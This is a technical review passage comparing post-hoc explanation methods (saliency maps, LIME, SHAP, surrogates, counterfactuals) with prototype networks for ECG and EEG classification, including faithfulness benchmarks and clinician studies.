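Grad-CAM replaces the weights with averaged gradients, so it works on other convolutional networks too. MTEX-CNN, one of the methods Małkus and colleagues compared with ProtoTSNet, applies Grad-CAM at two stages. The first stage processes each channel separately, and Grad-CAM shows which channels mattered. A later stage combines the channels, and Grad-CAM shows which time steps mattered.

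### Removing segments and fitting a surrogate

Occlusion replaces part of the input and subtracts the new output from the old one, so it needs no access to the inside of the network. LIME and SHAP also replace parts of the input, but in many combinations.

Suppose a black box gives a trace a probability of 0.90 for "early". The trace consists of a normal beat, the wide spike of an early beat and an upside-down wave after it. Replacing the spike with a flat line lowers the probability to 0.60. Flattening the wave instead lowers it to 0.80, and flattening both lowers it to 0.10. Flattening the normal beat never changes the probability.

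LIME creates many versions of the trace with random segments flattened, gives more weight to those closest to the original, and fits a linear surrogate model:

probability ≈ β₀ + Σ βⱼzⱼ

Here zⱼ is 1 if segment j is intact and 0 if it is flat, and βⱼ is the segment's importance. SHAP estimates Shapley values, which come from game theory. One way is to start with a flat trace, restore the segments one at a time in different orders, and average what each segment adds. The spike adds 0.70 if it is restored before the wave and 0.30 if it is restored after, so its Shapley value is 0.50.

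| Segment | Occlusion | LIME | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal beat | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wide spike | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Upside-down wave | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.30 |

The LIME figures come from a fit in which each flattened segment halves a version's weight. All three columns are correct, but they measure different things. The spike and the wave partly substitute for each other, so removing only one of them understates how much the network relies on both. The Shapley values add up to 0.80, the difference between the network's outputs for the real trace and a flat one. LIME's surrogate can only add the segments' separate effects, so it cannot represent the overlap. It predicts 0.28 for a flat trace, where the network's output is 0.10.

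These methods work much better with segments than with single time steps. Delaney and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which LIME did poorly on every dataset, apparently because a series has so many steps. *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (2025) compares several algorithms for choosing the segments, and reports that one of them, with its default settings, found only a single segment. SHAP would then give all the credit to the whole trace. Neves (2021), in a dissertation on explaining heartbeat classification, adds that most explanation methods treat the features as independent. A list of segment scores is a poor description of a lengthening interval between P wave and spike, because the lengthening is not a property of any one segment.

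### Three answers for one heartbeat

Integrated gradients, LIME and a prototype network might explain the early beat like this:

| Method | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | Which time steps influenced the output? | The spike accounts for 0.55 of the total of 0.80, mostly at its steep edges, and the wave for 0.25 |
| LIME | Which segments change the output? | The spike (0.43) and the wave (0.23) |
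| Prototype network | Which known cases does the beat resemble? | A real early beat, with a similarity of 0.90 and a contribution of 2.25 to the score for "early" |

Integrated gradients and LIME show a cardiologist that the spike mattered, but not whether its width, height or timing was the reason. The prototype shows what a typical early beat looks like, but not which of its features produced the similarity. The first two methods explain the black box the hospital already uses, while the prototype explains the label from a network the hospital would have to train.

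### How researchers test faithfulness

The most common test is deletion, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes two versions. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the output after removing the features with the highest scores, and sufficiency is the drop after removing everything else. In the example, flattening the spike and the wave lowers the probability by 0.80, while keeping only those two segments does not lower it, so an explanation that gives those segments the highest scores does perfectly on both measures.

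Deletion is difficult on time series because the replacement can carry a signal of its own. Flattening the spike of a normal beat leaves a P wave with no spike after it, which is how a missed beat looks. The probability of "normal" then falls partly because the flattening has added evidence for another class. Flattening a pause doesn't change the trace, because the pause was already flat, so the pause wrongly appears not to matter. Random noise avoids this problem but may produce a trace unlike anything in the training data. *ShapeX* (2025), which computes Shapley values for segments that match learned shapelets, acknowledges that a segment may keep some influence even after the method has altered it.

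In 2019, Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed also deleting the marked features from the training data and retraining, so that the network learns from data with the same kind of gaps. However, the retrained network may rely on different features from the original network, which is the one that needs explaining.

In a second kind of test, researchers plant a pattern at a known place in synthetic data and check whether the saliency map marks it. They measure precision, the share of marked steps that belong to the pattern, and recall, the share of the pattern that the map marks. *xaitimesynth* (2026) is a Python package for such tests.

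In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues introduced a third test, which randomises the network's weights or the training labels. A map that stays the same afterwards cannot depend on what the network learned. Some saliency methods that looked convincing on images failed the test. Passing it proves little, though, because a map can change with the network and still mark the wrong time steps.

### Benchmarks from 2020 and 2022

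In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (2020), Ismail, Gunady and colleagues ran the first large test of saliency methods on time series in which the informative values were known. They made 70 synthetic datasets, each with 50 channels and 50 time steps. In most datasets, they raised a block of values by 1 in one class and lowered it by 1 in the other. They trained four kinds of network and applied ten saliency methods to those that classified more than 95% of the series correctly.

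The saliency maps often highlighted the right time steps but marked nearly every channel at those steps, including the irrelevant ones. The type of network affected the results more than the choice of saliency method. With an LSTM, deleting the marked values lowered accuracy barely faster than deleting random ones. When Ismail and colleagues rearranged the same data into a single channel, the maps became clear. Saliency maps may therefore be more reliable for a one-channel heartbeat recording than for a twelve-lead ECG.

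Their remedy is to score time steps and channels separately, by masking each in turn and measuring how much the saliency map changes, then multiply the two scores. For one convolutional network, this raised the area under the precision–recall curve (1 is perfect) from 0.331 to 0.399 on one dataset and from 0.225 to 0.335 on another. The method takes much more computation, and the maps remain far from accurate.

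Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of post-hoc interpretability methods in time-series classification*, tried to make deletion fair. During training, they replaced random blocks of one to seven steps with noise, covering up to 80% of a series, so that the networks were already used to such gaps. They then replaced the highest-ranked steps with the same kind of noise and measured how quickly the output fell. These are some of the scores on ECGs, where higher is better:

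| Method | Bi-LSTM | Convolutional network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value sampling | 0.348 | 0.341 | 0.619 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.326 | 0.313 | 0.581 |
| DeepLiftShap | 0.156 | 0.465 | 0.539 |
| KernelShap | 0.099 | 0.025 | 0.150 |
| Random ranking | 0.088 | 0.047 | 0.156 |

Across three datasets and three networks, Shapley value sampling had the best or joint-best score in eight of nine cases, though it needed the most computation. KernelShap, which estimates Shapley values by fitting a linear surrogate much as LIME does, was no better than a random ranking on two of the three ECG networks. Methods with the same theoretical basis can therefore perform very differently. DeepLiftShap, which compares each neuron's activity with its activity on reference inputs, was the best method for the convolutional network but among the worst for the Bi-LSTM.

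Turbé and colleagues also found that the scores work only as a ranking. A time step with a score of 0.10 matters more than one with 0.05, but it does not necessarily account for 10% of the prediction. A prototype's contribution to a class score, by contrast, is an exact amount. Their test's main limitation is that it applies only to networks trained with random gaps, so a hospital could not use it to check explanations of a classifier trained without them.

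### Tests from 2025 and 2026

If deletion and known answers both measured faithfulness, they should usually agree. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, checked this on eight synthetic datasets. Each series had one channel, 150 steps and a single planted pattern, such as a pulse or a rising trend. The pattern was either stronger or longer in class 1 than in class 0. They trained two kinds of convolutional network and explained the outputs with gradients, integrated gradients and occlusion. Their deletion score is:

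DS = average of (probability after deleting the least important steps − probability after deleting the most important steps)

The maps for class 1 matched the known answers better than those for class 0 on seven of the eight datasets, but the class 0 maps did better under deletion on six. For individual series, the correlation between the two measures averaged between −0.18 and 0.29, depending on the dataset and class. Someone who relied on deletion would often have picked the less accurate maps. Five years earlier, Ismail and colleagues had noticed that the methods with the steepest drops in accuracy after deletion mostly had the lowest precision and recall.

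The choice of replacement also affected the scores. In one dataset, the classes differed in the height of a rising trend. For the class with the higher trend, integrated gradients scored 0.33 when Baer and colleagues replaced the marked steps with noise and 0.72 when they used zeros, although the network and the maps were the same. *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* (2025), which tests five methods on four datasets, also found that the best replacement varies with the data and the network. Because averages hide further variation, *Revisiting the robustness of post-hoc interpretability methods* (2024) looks at how the drops are distributed across individual series, which is closer to what a cardiologist reading one patient's map needs to know.

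Known answers are not a perfect standard either. They record where researchers put the pattern, and a network may need only part of it. Baer and colleagues point out that a network can recognise a sudden rise in level from the moment of the jump, so a faithful map would mark a few time steps and score badly for missing the rest. The same problem arises with real ECGs. *TimeSAE* (2026) evaluates its explanations on arrhythmia recordings by taking the spike as the correct answer. But an early beat also follows a shorter gap than usual, and if a network relied on that gap, marking it would be faithful but would lower the map's score.

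*Beyond Local Inspection* (2026) avoids this confusion by stating that it measures plausibility, not faithfulness. It compares 13 gradient-based methods on networks trained on PTB-XL, using masks marking where clinical guidelines tell doctors to look for four heart conditions. One reason for the test is a suspicion that the methods highlight the tall spike simply because it is tall, even when the diagnosis depends on a low, flat part of the trace.

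Comparing post-hoc explanations with built-in ones is even harder. *CoLaX* tests both kinds, including the built-in explanations of MILLET, a classifier that scores each time point as part of its calculation. Precision, recall and deletion all suit MILLET because its explanation has the same form as a saliency map. A prototype network explains a prediction with a list of similar cases, so researchers would have to turn each match into a map before scoring it, and the score would then depend on the conversion as well as the explanation.

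### ProtoFac: prototypes for a finished network

Examples can also explain a network that makes no use of them. Das, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks through Prototype Factorization*, take a trained network, leave all its weights unchanged and look for prototypes in one of its layers. Their method, ProtoFac, has four steps:

1. Run the training examples through the network and store each one's vector at the chosen layer as a row of a matrix A.
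2. Find a matrix of prototypes H and a matrix of weights W whose product is close to A. No weight may be negative, and each example's weights must add up to 1.
3. Feed WH into the remaining layers and adjust both matrices so that the resulting labels match the original network's.
4. Every few rounds, project the prototypes onto real examples or segments, and refit the weights.

A heartbeat's explanation might then be "0.8 of this early beat and 0.2 of that one", which looks much like an explanation from ProSeNet. Das and colleagues tested ProtoFac on a residual convolutional network that classified 98.2% of MIT-BIH beats correctly:

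| Layer replaced | Prototypes | Same label as the network (%) | Correct label (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First block | 60 | 95.1 | 81.2 |
| Second block | 50 | 97.6 | 95.9 |
| Third block | 50 | 98.2 | 97.3 |
| Fully connected layer | 50 | 100.0 | 98.3 |

The first row cannot be right if both percentages refer to the same beats. A surrogate that agrees on 95.1% of beats with a network that is correct on 98.2% must be correct on at least 93.3%. In the other rows, the surrogate imitates the network better at layers closer to the output. But by the last layer, the network has already separated the classes, so 50 prototypes can easily reproduce its labels. They don't explain what the earlier layers did.

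Perfect agreement is also less impressive than it sounds. To explain new heartbeats, ProtoFac keeps the prototypes and fits new weights with a similar procedure. If that procedure still rewards agreement with the network's label, ProtoFac needs that label as an input to produce the explanation.

Małkus and colleagues classify ProtoFac as post-hoc and ProSeNet as built-in, although both show real heartbeats with weights. The difference is that deleting a prototype changes the class scores in ProSeNet, while in ProtoFac it changes only the surrogate and not the original network's output. *Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks* (2024) applies a related idea to image classifiers and keeps their accuracy.

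*Natural Example-Based Explainability* (2023), a survey, makes the same distinction between prototypes added to a model afterwards and classifiers built on prototypes. Some added prototypes are only loosely connected to the model. In *XAI for Time Series Classification*, Håvardstun, Ferri and colleagues explain a black box by showing three typical series per class, chosen by clustering the raw series, so two networks that work quite differently could receive the same prototypes. Such examples are useful for learning what the classes look like, but they would probably fail Adebayo's randomisation test.

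### Counterfactuals from real neighbours

Native Guide relies more directly on the network. It copies a growing stretch of a real heartbeat from another class into the one being explained until the network's label changes. Delaney and colleagues use a class activation map to choose which part to copy first. In the worst case, the method returns the whole training example.

A counterfactual is guaranteed to change the network's label, because the method checks the label of the altered trace. Saliency maps come with no such guarantee. But the altered trace does not show that the replaced stretch was the reason for the original label, or that no smaller change would have worked. Copying a stretch of one patient's heartbeat into another's may also create a trace that no heart would produce.

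Some counterfactual methods make large changes. *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (2026) includes plots of synthetic data in which CoMTE and AB-CF altered a large part of the series, and a third method, M-CELS, usually failed to change the label. The paper presents a competing method, so its choice of examples may not be neutral.

### Keeping the stronger model

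The best argument for post-hoc methods is that they don't change the model. Prototypes can lower accuracy by a few percentage points, and a hospital may reasonably prefer a more accurate model even if its explanations are approximate. Occlusion, LIME and SHAP also work on models that have no gradients. The 2025 study of SHAP applied it to a random forest and to MiniRocket, a faster relative of the ROCKET method that outperformed ProtoTSNet.

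Post-hoc methods can also provide information that prototype networks do not. Turbé and colleagues used Shapley values to explain a network that detects right bundle branch block, a delay in the signal to the right side of the heart. The values highlighted a feature that cardiologists use for this diagnosis, and showed that the network relied almost entirely on one lead, although doctors also check others. ProtoECGNet's matches could not have revealed this because they cover all twelve leads at once. *Shift-Invariant Feature Attribution in the Application of Wireless Electrocardiograms* (2026) cites a study in which SHAP and LIME largely agreed with cardiologists about the signs of conduction disorders.

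Agreement with cardiologists is encouraging, but it is only evidence that a map is plausible. Shaulian, Zeltser and Makaryus (2026), in *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs*, warn that different methods can give different maps for the same ECG, and advise doctors to treat the maps as a source of hypotheses. Their advice seems right, and such hypotheses are often useful. For example, if a map suggests that a network relies on one lead, engineers can test the network on recordings where that lead is noisy or missing.

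Engineers could use the same approach on a prototype network. They could estimate which leads produced a match by flattening one lead at a time and recalculating the prototype's similarity score. This would be a post-hoc explanation of the network's built-in explanation, and it would depend on how the encoder represents a flat lead.

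## When a prototype explanation is faithful and when it misleads

A prototype network's explanation shows how the similarities to prototypes lead to the output, but not how the encoder produced those similarities from the signal. Sethi and colleagues call ProtoECGNet's explanations "faithful by design" because they come from similarity to real training examples. The phrase is accurate for the first of these steps but not the second, where most misleading explanations begin.

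### From similarities to the output

ProSeNet, SCNpro and ProtoPNet calculate a class's score by adding up the prototypes' contributions, so a full list of those contributions shows exactly how the score was calculated. Deleting a prototype changes the score by exactly the amount listed, and researchers don't have to choose a replacement for it, as they do when they delete measurements to test a saliency map.

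The list must be complete, though. It would be incomplete if it left out the extra factor by which Jiang and colleagues' trained ProtoTS model multiplied every curve, or the LSTM that processes ProtoryNet's matches. More often, a display leaves out most of the prototypes to save space. A simple remedy is to print the total contribution of the omitted prototypes. Suppose the score for "early" is 2.60 and the display shows one prototype, which contributed 2.25. Printing the remaining 0.35 would show the cardiologist that this prototype accounts for most of the score. If the remainder were 2.00, the cardiologist would know to ask to see more prototypes.

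Readers can learn little from a similarity score alone. In one of ProtoECGNet's examples, a patient's ECG has a similarity of 9.0872 to a heart-attack prototype. The score is a cosine multiplied by a constant, so a reader needs the constant to know how close this is to a perfect match, and the prototype's weight to know how much the match added to the diagnosis. The closest prototype may also belong to the wrong class, as it did for 92% of the gestures in one of ProtoTSNet's classes.

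### Similar vectors, different signals

People who see two matched recordings side by side tend to assume that their vectors are close because the recordings look alike. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi et al., 2021) tests this assumption on images. If it holds, ProtoPNet should score two image patches as similar exactly when a person would. The researchers trained the network to recognise 200 bird species with each of three encoders, then looked for patches that look alike but score as dissimilar and patches that look different but score as similar.

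To find patches that only the network scores as similar, they did the following:

1. Take a correctly classified photograph and a prototype that the network finds in a sensible place, such as the bird's head.
2. Choose a place where the prototype does not belong, such as the stomach.
3. Adjust the pixels in both places, over 40 small steps, to raise the similarity at the stomach and lower it at the head. No pixel value may change by more than 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

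In one example, after changes too small for people to see, the network matched the head prototype to the bird's stomach with a higher similarity than it had given the real head, though it still classified the species correctly.

In the second experiment, Hoffmann and colleagues looked for images that a person finds similar but the network does not. They applied strong JPEG compression, which leaves faint traces, to the photographs of 100 of the 200 species and trained the network on the mixture. They tested it on compressed and uncompressed versions of the same photographs. In their examples, the two versions look almost identical, but the uncompressed one had a much lower similarity to the prototype. Accuracy also dropped. The network had apparently learned to use compression as a sign of certain species, but its explanations showed only matching parts of birds.

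Deliberate noise can fool most neural networks, so the first result is not very surprising. The explanation even helps expose the fault, because anyone can see the box is on the stomach. The JPEG result is more worrying because nobody attacked the network and the explanation looked right. Something similar could easily happen with heartbeats. If most of the early beats came from one hospital, whose machines filter the signal in their own way, a network could match beats by the filter's effects. Engineers could check for this by applying each hospital's filter to the other's recordings and recalculating the similarities. Hoffmann and colleagues found that training on altered images made ProtoPNet more robust but less accurate.

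A prototype explanation can mislead even when its prototypes are projected onto real examples. Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, replaced the prototypes of a bird classifier with the nearest vectors from photographs of cars. The network then identified birds with 85% accuracy by comparing them with patches of cars. The explanation still shows exactly how the network sums these similarities to predict the species, and the car patches really are the network's prototypes. Readers would notice a whole car, but Baniecki and Biecek warn that they may miss the manipulation when a display shows only small patches. A fraction of a second of ECG gives a reader about as little context.

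### A test with brain recordings

Both of these studies used photographs. *This EEG Looks Like These EEGs* comes closer to testing the assumption on time series. It concerns EEGs, recordings of the brain's electrical activity, and the task is to detect brief discharges that indicate epilepsy. Five specialists looked at 100 one-second recordings that clearly contained a discharge. For each one, they ranked four possible matches by similarity, without knowing how the researchers had chosen them:

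| Source of the match | Ranked first (%) |
|---|---|
| EEG-ProtoPNet, a prototype network | 5.2 |
| Random recording with the same label | 10.4 |
| Deep kNN, nearest neighbours in a black box's latent space | 37.0 |
| ProtoEEG-kNN | 47.4 |

EEG-ProtoPNet labelled 80.2% of the test recordings correctly, compared with 77.1% for SpikeNet, an existing black box. Yet the specialists ranked a random recording first twice as often as they did EEG-ProtoPNet's best match. A network can evidently classify well by similarity without finding recordings that look similar to an expert. A small set of prototypes may contain nothing very close to most recordings. That would explain why the matches did no better than random recordings, but not why they did worse. The prototypes may also have been unusual recordings, which could explain the rest of the difference.

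ProtoEEG-kNN, the model that the paper proposes, differs from an ordinary prototype network in two ways. It adds three measurements of the signal to the usual comparison of latent vectors:

similarity = λ₁·latent + λ₂·range + λ₃·variance + λ₄·spectrum

The four weights add up to 1, and a loss term discourages the model from relying mainly on the latent part. After training, the model drops its learned prototypes, compares each input with all 12,411 training recordings, and outputs the average label of the ten nearest.

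The larger set of recordings seems to have helped much more than the measurements. According to the paper, EEG-ProtoPNet is the same model before this replacement and already uses the measurements, so they cannot explain the rise from 5.2% to 47.4%. Deep kNN lacks the measurements but can choose from the whole training set, and it reached 37.0%. The measurements may account for some of the remaining ten points, though the two models' latent spaces were also trained differently. Leaving out the measurements lowered accuracy only from 81.2% to 80.9%. The evidence that the measurements improve the matches is an illustrated example.

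ProtoEEG-kNN's last step is easy to check because it averages the labels of ten neighbours. A display of the two best matches therefore shows only two of the ten labels used. Drawing on stored cases gives closer matches, but as with any k-nearest neighbours method, nobody can look through all the cases in advance.

### The marked segment and the signal behind it

A plot from ProtoECGNet's shape branch highlights 0.94 seconds of a recording, although the match can depend on about five seconds. The encoder turns the ten-second recording into 32 vectors and a prototype covers three of them, so the plot highlights 3/32 of the recording. Sethi and colleagues call this window "exact", but it shows only the position of the vectors.

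The longer figure follows from the encoder's layers. If a layer's inputs are s steps apart and its filter is w inputs wide, the layer adds (w − 1)s steps to the receptive field. For the standard ResNet-18 encoder, this gives:

| Part of the encoder | Spacing of its outputs (steps) | Receptive field (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| First convolution, width 7 | 2 | 7 |
| Pooling, width 3 | 4 | 11 |
| Four convolutions, width 3 | 4 | 43 |
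| Four more | 8 | 99 |
| Four more | 16 | 211 |
| Four more | 32 | 435 |

ProtoECGNet's modified first filter is also 7 steps wide in time, and its encoder also ends with 32 vectors, so the same figures should apply. A prototype's three vectors are spaced 32 steps apart, so together they cover 64 more steps than a single vector, for a total of 499 steps, or about five seconds.

At 75 beats a minute, the highlighted window contains about one heartbeat and the receptive field contains about six. A cardiologist might attribute the match to the shape of one beat when the intervals around it also contributed. The similarity score is an average over the five best-matching windows, so a plot that highlights only one leaves out the other four.

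Five seconds is an upper limit. According to *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017), inputs near the centre of a receptive field have the most influence, which falls off towards the edges roughly like a bell curve, so only a fraction of the field matters in practice. For ProtoECGNet, that fraction may be much shorter than five seconds, but nothing in the design keeps it within 0.94 seconds.

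Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, measured the same problem in image networks. ProtoPNet draws a box around the part of a photograph where a prototype's similarity is highest. They changed only the pixels outside the box, choosing the changes that would lower the similarity most. If the box contained everything the match depended on, the similarity would stay the same. These are some of their results on birds:

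| Version of ProtoPNet | Fall in similarity (%) | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, ResNet-34 encoder | 23.7 | 76.4 | 68.2 |
| Trained with masking | 5.0 | 78.6 | 77.0 |
| Trained with masking and alignment | 1.7 | 76.5 | 74.0 |
| Standard, VGG-16 encoder | 7.0 | 71.0 | 64.9 |

An optimiser searched for the most damaging changes, so the figures show how much a match can depend on its surroundings, not how much it usually does.

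Masking covers random rectangles of the training images with grey or noise. Alignment runs each image through the network a second time with everything outside the marked area blacked out, and penalises any difference between the two similarity maps. Together they nearly eliminated the problem without lowering accuracy on normal photographs, although alignment made training take about 40% longer. Masking alone worked well on birds, but on a set of car photographs the similarity still fell by 28.3%, compared with 28.4% without masking.

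The VGG-16 encoder has a narrower receptive field, which probably explains why its matches depended less on their surroundings. It was also less accurate from the start. SCNpro goes further by using a single convolutional layer, so its matches depend only on the marked segment, but such short segments are unsuitable for rhythm. Alignment looks more promising for a model like ProtoECGNet because it leaves the encoder's design unchanged, but it would need testing on ECGs.

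### Which property produced the match

Even if the marked segment is correct, the reader does not know what about it produced the match. Suppose a new heartbeat has a similarity of 0.90 to the prototype of an early beat. An engineer could change one property of the new beat at a time and recalculate the score:

| Change to the new beat | Similarity |
|---|---|
| None | 0.90 |
| Spike reduced to normal height | 0.88 |
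| Spike narrowed to normal width | 0.86 |
| Beat moved to its normal time | 0.35 |

In this example, the match depends mainly on timing, although the wide spike is the most noticeable feature. This explanation is post hoc, like the rules Gagliardi and colleagues wrote for their sleep prototypes, and it has the same weaknesses as occlusion.

Even a clear picture of the prototype does not show whether the explanation is faithful. In *New avenues for understanding what deep networks learn from EEG*, Schirrmeister and Ball (2025) built EEG-InvNet, which classifies two-second EEGs as healthy or pathological. Every layer can run backwards, so each latent vector corresponds to one signal, and drawing a prototype requires no separate decoder. They took the centre of each class in latent space and calculated the matching signal for all 21 electrodes. The network was 85.5% accurate, similar to conventional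 networks.

The healthy prototype shows a strong alpha rhythm, a regular wave, at the back of the head. Schirrmeister and Ball warn that a prominent rhythm like this need not indicate the class by itself, because other features of the signal may also contribute. They therefore looked for signals at a single electrode that would indicate a class whatever the other electrodes recorded, but for several electrodes they could not find a clear one. The full prototypes show a wave at those electrodes too, and a neurologist could easily assume it is meaningful. The prototypes still helped suggest what to investigate. They drew attention to very slow waves at the front of the head, below 0.5 cycles a second, and a closer look at the recordings confirmed that the two classes differ there.

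Comparing signals directly makes it easier to tell which properties count. Schirrmeister and Ball also trained a much smaller network, EEG-CosNet, to imitate EEG-InvNet:

1. Each of 64 filters combines the electrodes into one signal, using fixed weights.
2. The network slides a one-second waveform along this signal and calculates the cosine similarity at each position, ignoring the sign.
3. It averages the results over time.
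4. It multiplies the 64 averages by weights and turns the sum into a probability.

The formula shows what a match depends on. The patterns (1, 3, 1) and (2, 6, 2) have a cosine of 1, so the height of a wave makes no difference. An upside-down copy counts as much as an upright one because the network ignores the sign, and averaging over time removes the order of events. These conclusions would not follow if the network calculated the cosine between latent vectors, as ProtoPGTN does. But such a small network can represent less. Schirrmeister and Ball note that compact networks are easier to explain faithfully but often less accurate.

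ProtoEEG-kNN's added measurements fall between these two approaches. A neurologist can check on the plot that two channels have a similar range, but none of the three measurements (range, variance and spectrum) captures timing. Rearranging the values leaves the range and variance unchanged, and the spectrum shows how strong each frequency is but not when it occurs. If a spike comes at the same moment in two recordings, only the unexplained latent part of the score can reflect that similarity.

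### Inputs unlike every prototype

Some prototype is always the nearest, even if the input resembles none of them, as with a recording from a loose electrode. How the model converts distances into scores determines whether a reader can notice the poor match. ProSeNet's similarities would all be very low, which would warn the reader if the display included them. ProtoTS's weights would give no such warning because they reflect only relative distances.

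ConceptTime, the classifier introduced in *Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series*, also classifies by relative distances but keeps the absolute ones for a separate score:

1. A forecaster, which the researchers train without labels and then freeze, predicts the likely range of each next measurement.
2. The program divides the series into segments, placing the boundaries where the measurements depart most from the forecast.
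3. It describes each segment with statistics such as the average forecast and the pattern of the errors, and compares these with 8 to 32 prototypes, which are the centres of clusters in the training data.
4. A small transformer predicts the class from the segments' similarities to the prototypes.
5. The program calculates a fidelity score, F = exp(−D/τ), where D is the average distance from a segment to its nearest prototype and τ is the median distance in the training data.

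With τ = 1, a series with a single segment has a fidelity of 0.37 if the nearest prototype is at a distance of 1.00, and 0.00002 if it is at 11.00. The model could abstain when fidelity falls below some threshold and pass the case to a person.

The researchers added noise to smartphone sensor recordings of people's movements and tested whether the score could separate the noisy recordings from the originals. Its AUROC rose from 0.864 to 0.992 as the noise became stronger. The classifier's highest class probability, which engineers often use as a measure of confidence, did little better than guessing, as did the distances from two other models that compare segments with learned patterns. Keeping the distance is therefore not enough. The vectors must also describe something that changes when the input becomes abnormal.

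Noise is an easy test for a model built on a forecaster because noise is unpredictable. An arrhythmia that was missing from the training data would be harder to detect. The average in the formula can also hide a single strange segment. Nine segments at a distance of 0.5 and one at 5.5 have an average of 1.0, the same as ten ordinary segments at 1.0. A long recording with one missed beat might produce distances like these, and the largest distance would then be a better warning than the average.

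A score based on distance to the prototypes cannot detect an unusual input whose vector lies close to one of them. In Hoffmann and colleagues' first experiment, noise made the model rate a bird's stomach as very similar to a head, and a distance threshold would have accepted that match.

ConceptTime also deliberately matches segments by how they depart from the forecast, so two segments can match even if their waveforms look different. On the smartphone data, describing segments by the forecaster's average predictions and uncertainty gave a classification accuracy of 87.7%, compared with 42.7% for describing them by their raw shape. But someone comparing plots of two matching segments may see no resemblance, and would have to look at the forecast as well to understand the match.

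### Prototypes, saliency maps and surrogates compared

The ConceptTime study ranks segments by their closeness to a prototype and uses a deletion test to compare this ranking with post-hoc methods on the same classifier. Lower scores are better because they mean that accuracy fell faster as the researchers deleted the top-ranked segments. The closeness ranking had the best score on epilepsy recordings, 0.804. On the smartphone data it scored 0.418, slightly worse than the 0.411 of GradientSHAP, which estimates Shapley values from gradients. Neither approach has a clear advantage in this test. The closeness ranking also does not fully explain the calculation, because a transformer determines how much each segment counts.

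The three kinds of explanation differ more in which questions they can answer:

| Question | Prototype network | Saliency map | Surrogate model |
|---|---|---|---|
| How does the output follow from the quantities shown? | Exact if the output is a sum and every term is shown | Approximate | Exact for the surrogate, approximate for the original model |
| Which part of the input mattered? | Missing for whole-sequence prototypes; approximate for segments, unless the receptive field fits inside the marked segment | Approximate | Approximate |
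| Which property of that part mattered? | Missing, unless the comparison uses the signal or named measurements | Missing | Missing, unless its inputs are named properties |
| Which known cases are similar? | Exact in latent space, approximate to the eye | Missing | Missing |
| Is the input unlike the training data? | Approximate, if the model keeps the distances | Missing | Missing |

Saliency maps get an unfavorable entry in the first row because the network never uses their values to compute its output, whereas it does add up the prototypes' contributions. This is true even of integrated gradients, which add up exactly to the difference between two outputs. The advantage of saliency maps is that their scores refer to points on the trace, so a cardiologist can use one to get at least a rough idea of whether the network relied on a stretch of electrical noise. The cardiologist couldn't learn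 this from a list of similarities without also testing the encoder.

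## Whether prototype explanations help people

Researchers have tested prototype explanations on people in four ways. For the heartbeat task, they might ask a cardiologist these questions:

| What the test measures | Question |
|---|---|
| Whether the prototypes look right | Is this recording a good example of an early beat? |
| Whether people agree with the match | Does this patient's beat resemble the prototype the model matched it to? |
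| Whether people decide better | What kind of beat does this patient have? (asked with and without the explanation) |
| Whether people catch the model's errors | Is the model's label correct? (asked partly about cases where it is wrong) |

A model that does well on one test may do poorly on another. EEG-ProtoPNet classified EEGs well, but specialists tended to prefer random recordings to its matches. Two physicians rated ProtoECGNet's prototypes, but only on whether they looked right. Patients benefit only if doctors make better decisions or catch more errors, and few studies have measured either.

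### ProtoPMed-EEG

The most direct test of whether prototype explanations improve people's decisions about time series comes from intensive care. Doctors find seizures in about 20% of severely ill patients whose brain activity they monitor for an altered mental state. Nearly 40% of monitored patients have seizure-like patterns that may also be harmful. Barnett, Guo and colleagues built a prototype network, ProtoPMed-EEG, to tell these patterns apart (*Improving Clinician Performance in Classifying EEG Patterns on the Ictal–Interictal Injury Continuum*, 2024). It sorts 50-second EEGs into six categories: seizures, periodic discharges on one side of the brain or both, slow rhythmic waves on one side or both, and everything else.

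Even experts often disagree about these categories. The dataset contains 50,697 recordings from 2,711 patients, labeled by 124 raters. On average, two raters agreed only 52% of the time. Barnett and colleagues treated the most common vote as the correct label and kept each patient's recordings in either the training set or the test set.

The preprint, *Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum* (Barnett, Guo and colleagues, 2022), describes the network in detail. The network's encoder comes from SPaRCNet, an existing black box. The encoder turns each 10 seconds of EEG into 255 numbers and joins five of these lists into a vector of 1,275. The network compares this vector with 45 prototypes, using cosine similarity multiplied by 64. Each category has five prototypes of its own, and each of the 15 possible pairs of categories shares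 one. A shared prototype begins training with a weight of 1 to both of its categories and −1 to the other four, so it can represent a recording partway between them. The projection step searches only recordings with at least 20 expert votes, so a doctor can see how the experts were divided on every prototype.

ProtoPMed-EEG had an average AUROC of 0.91, compared with 0.89 for SPaRCNet. Barnett and colleagues call the difference significant, but SPaRCNet was designed for 10-second recordings, so the extra 40 seconds may explain part of it. When they repeatedly resampled the test set by patient, ProtoPMed-EEG had the higher AUROC in only 77% of the samples. On recordings from another hospital, its AUROC was 0.85.

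The full display shows the patient's EEG beside the three nearest prototypes, with each prototype's similarity, weight and contribution to the score. In Barnett and colleagues' example, the similarities are 0.911, 0.900 and 0.760, and the corresponding contributions are 0.392, 0.334 and 0.417, so the least similar prototype contributed the most.

### Eight clinicians and 100 recordings

The clinicians in the study saw a simpler display, which showed the new EEG, one prototype labeled with its category, and a bar chart of the model's probabilities for the six categories. It left out the similarity, the weight and the other 44 prototypes, so they could not follow how the model had reached its answer.

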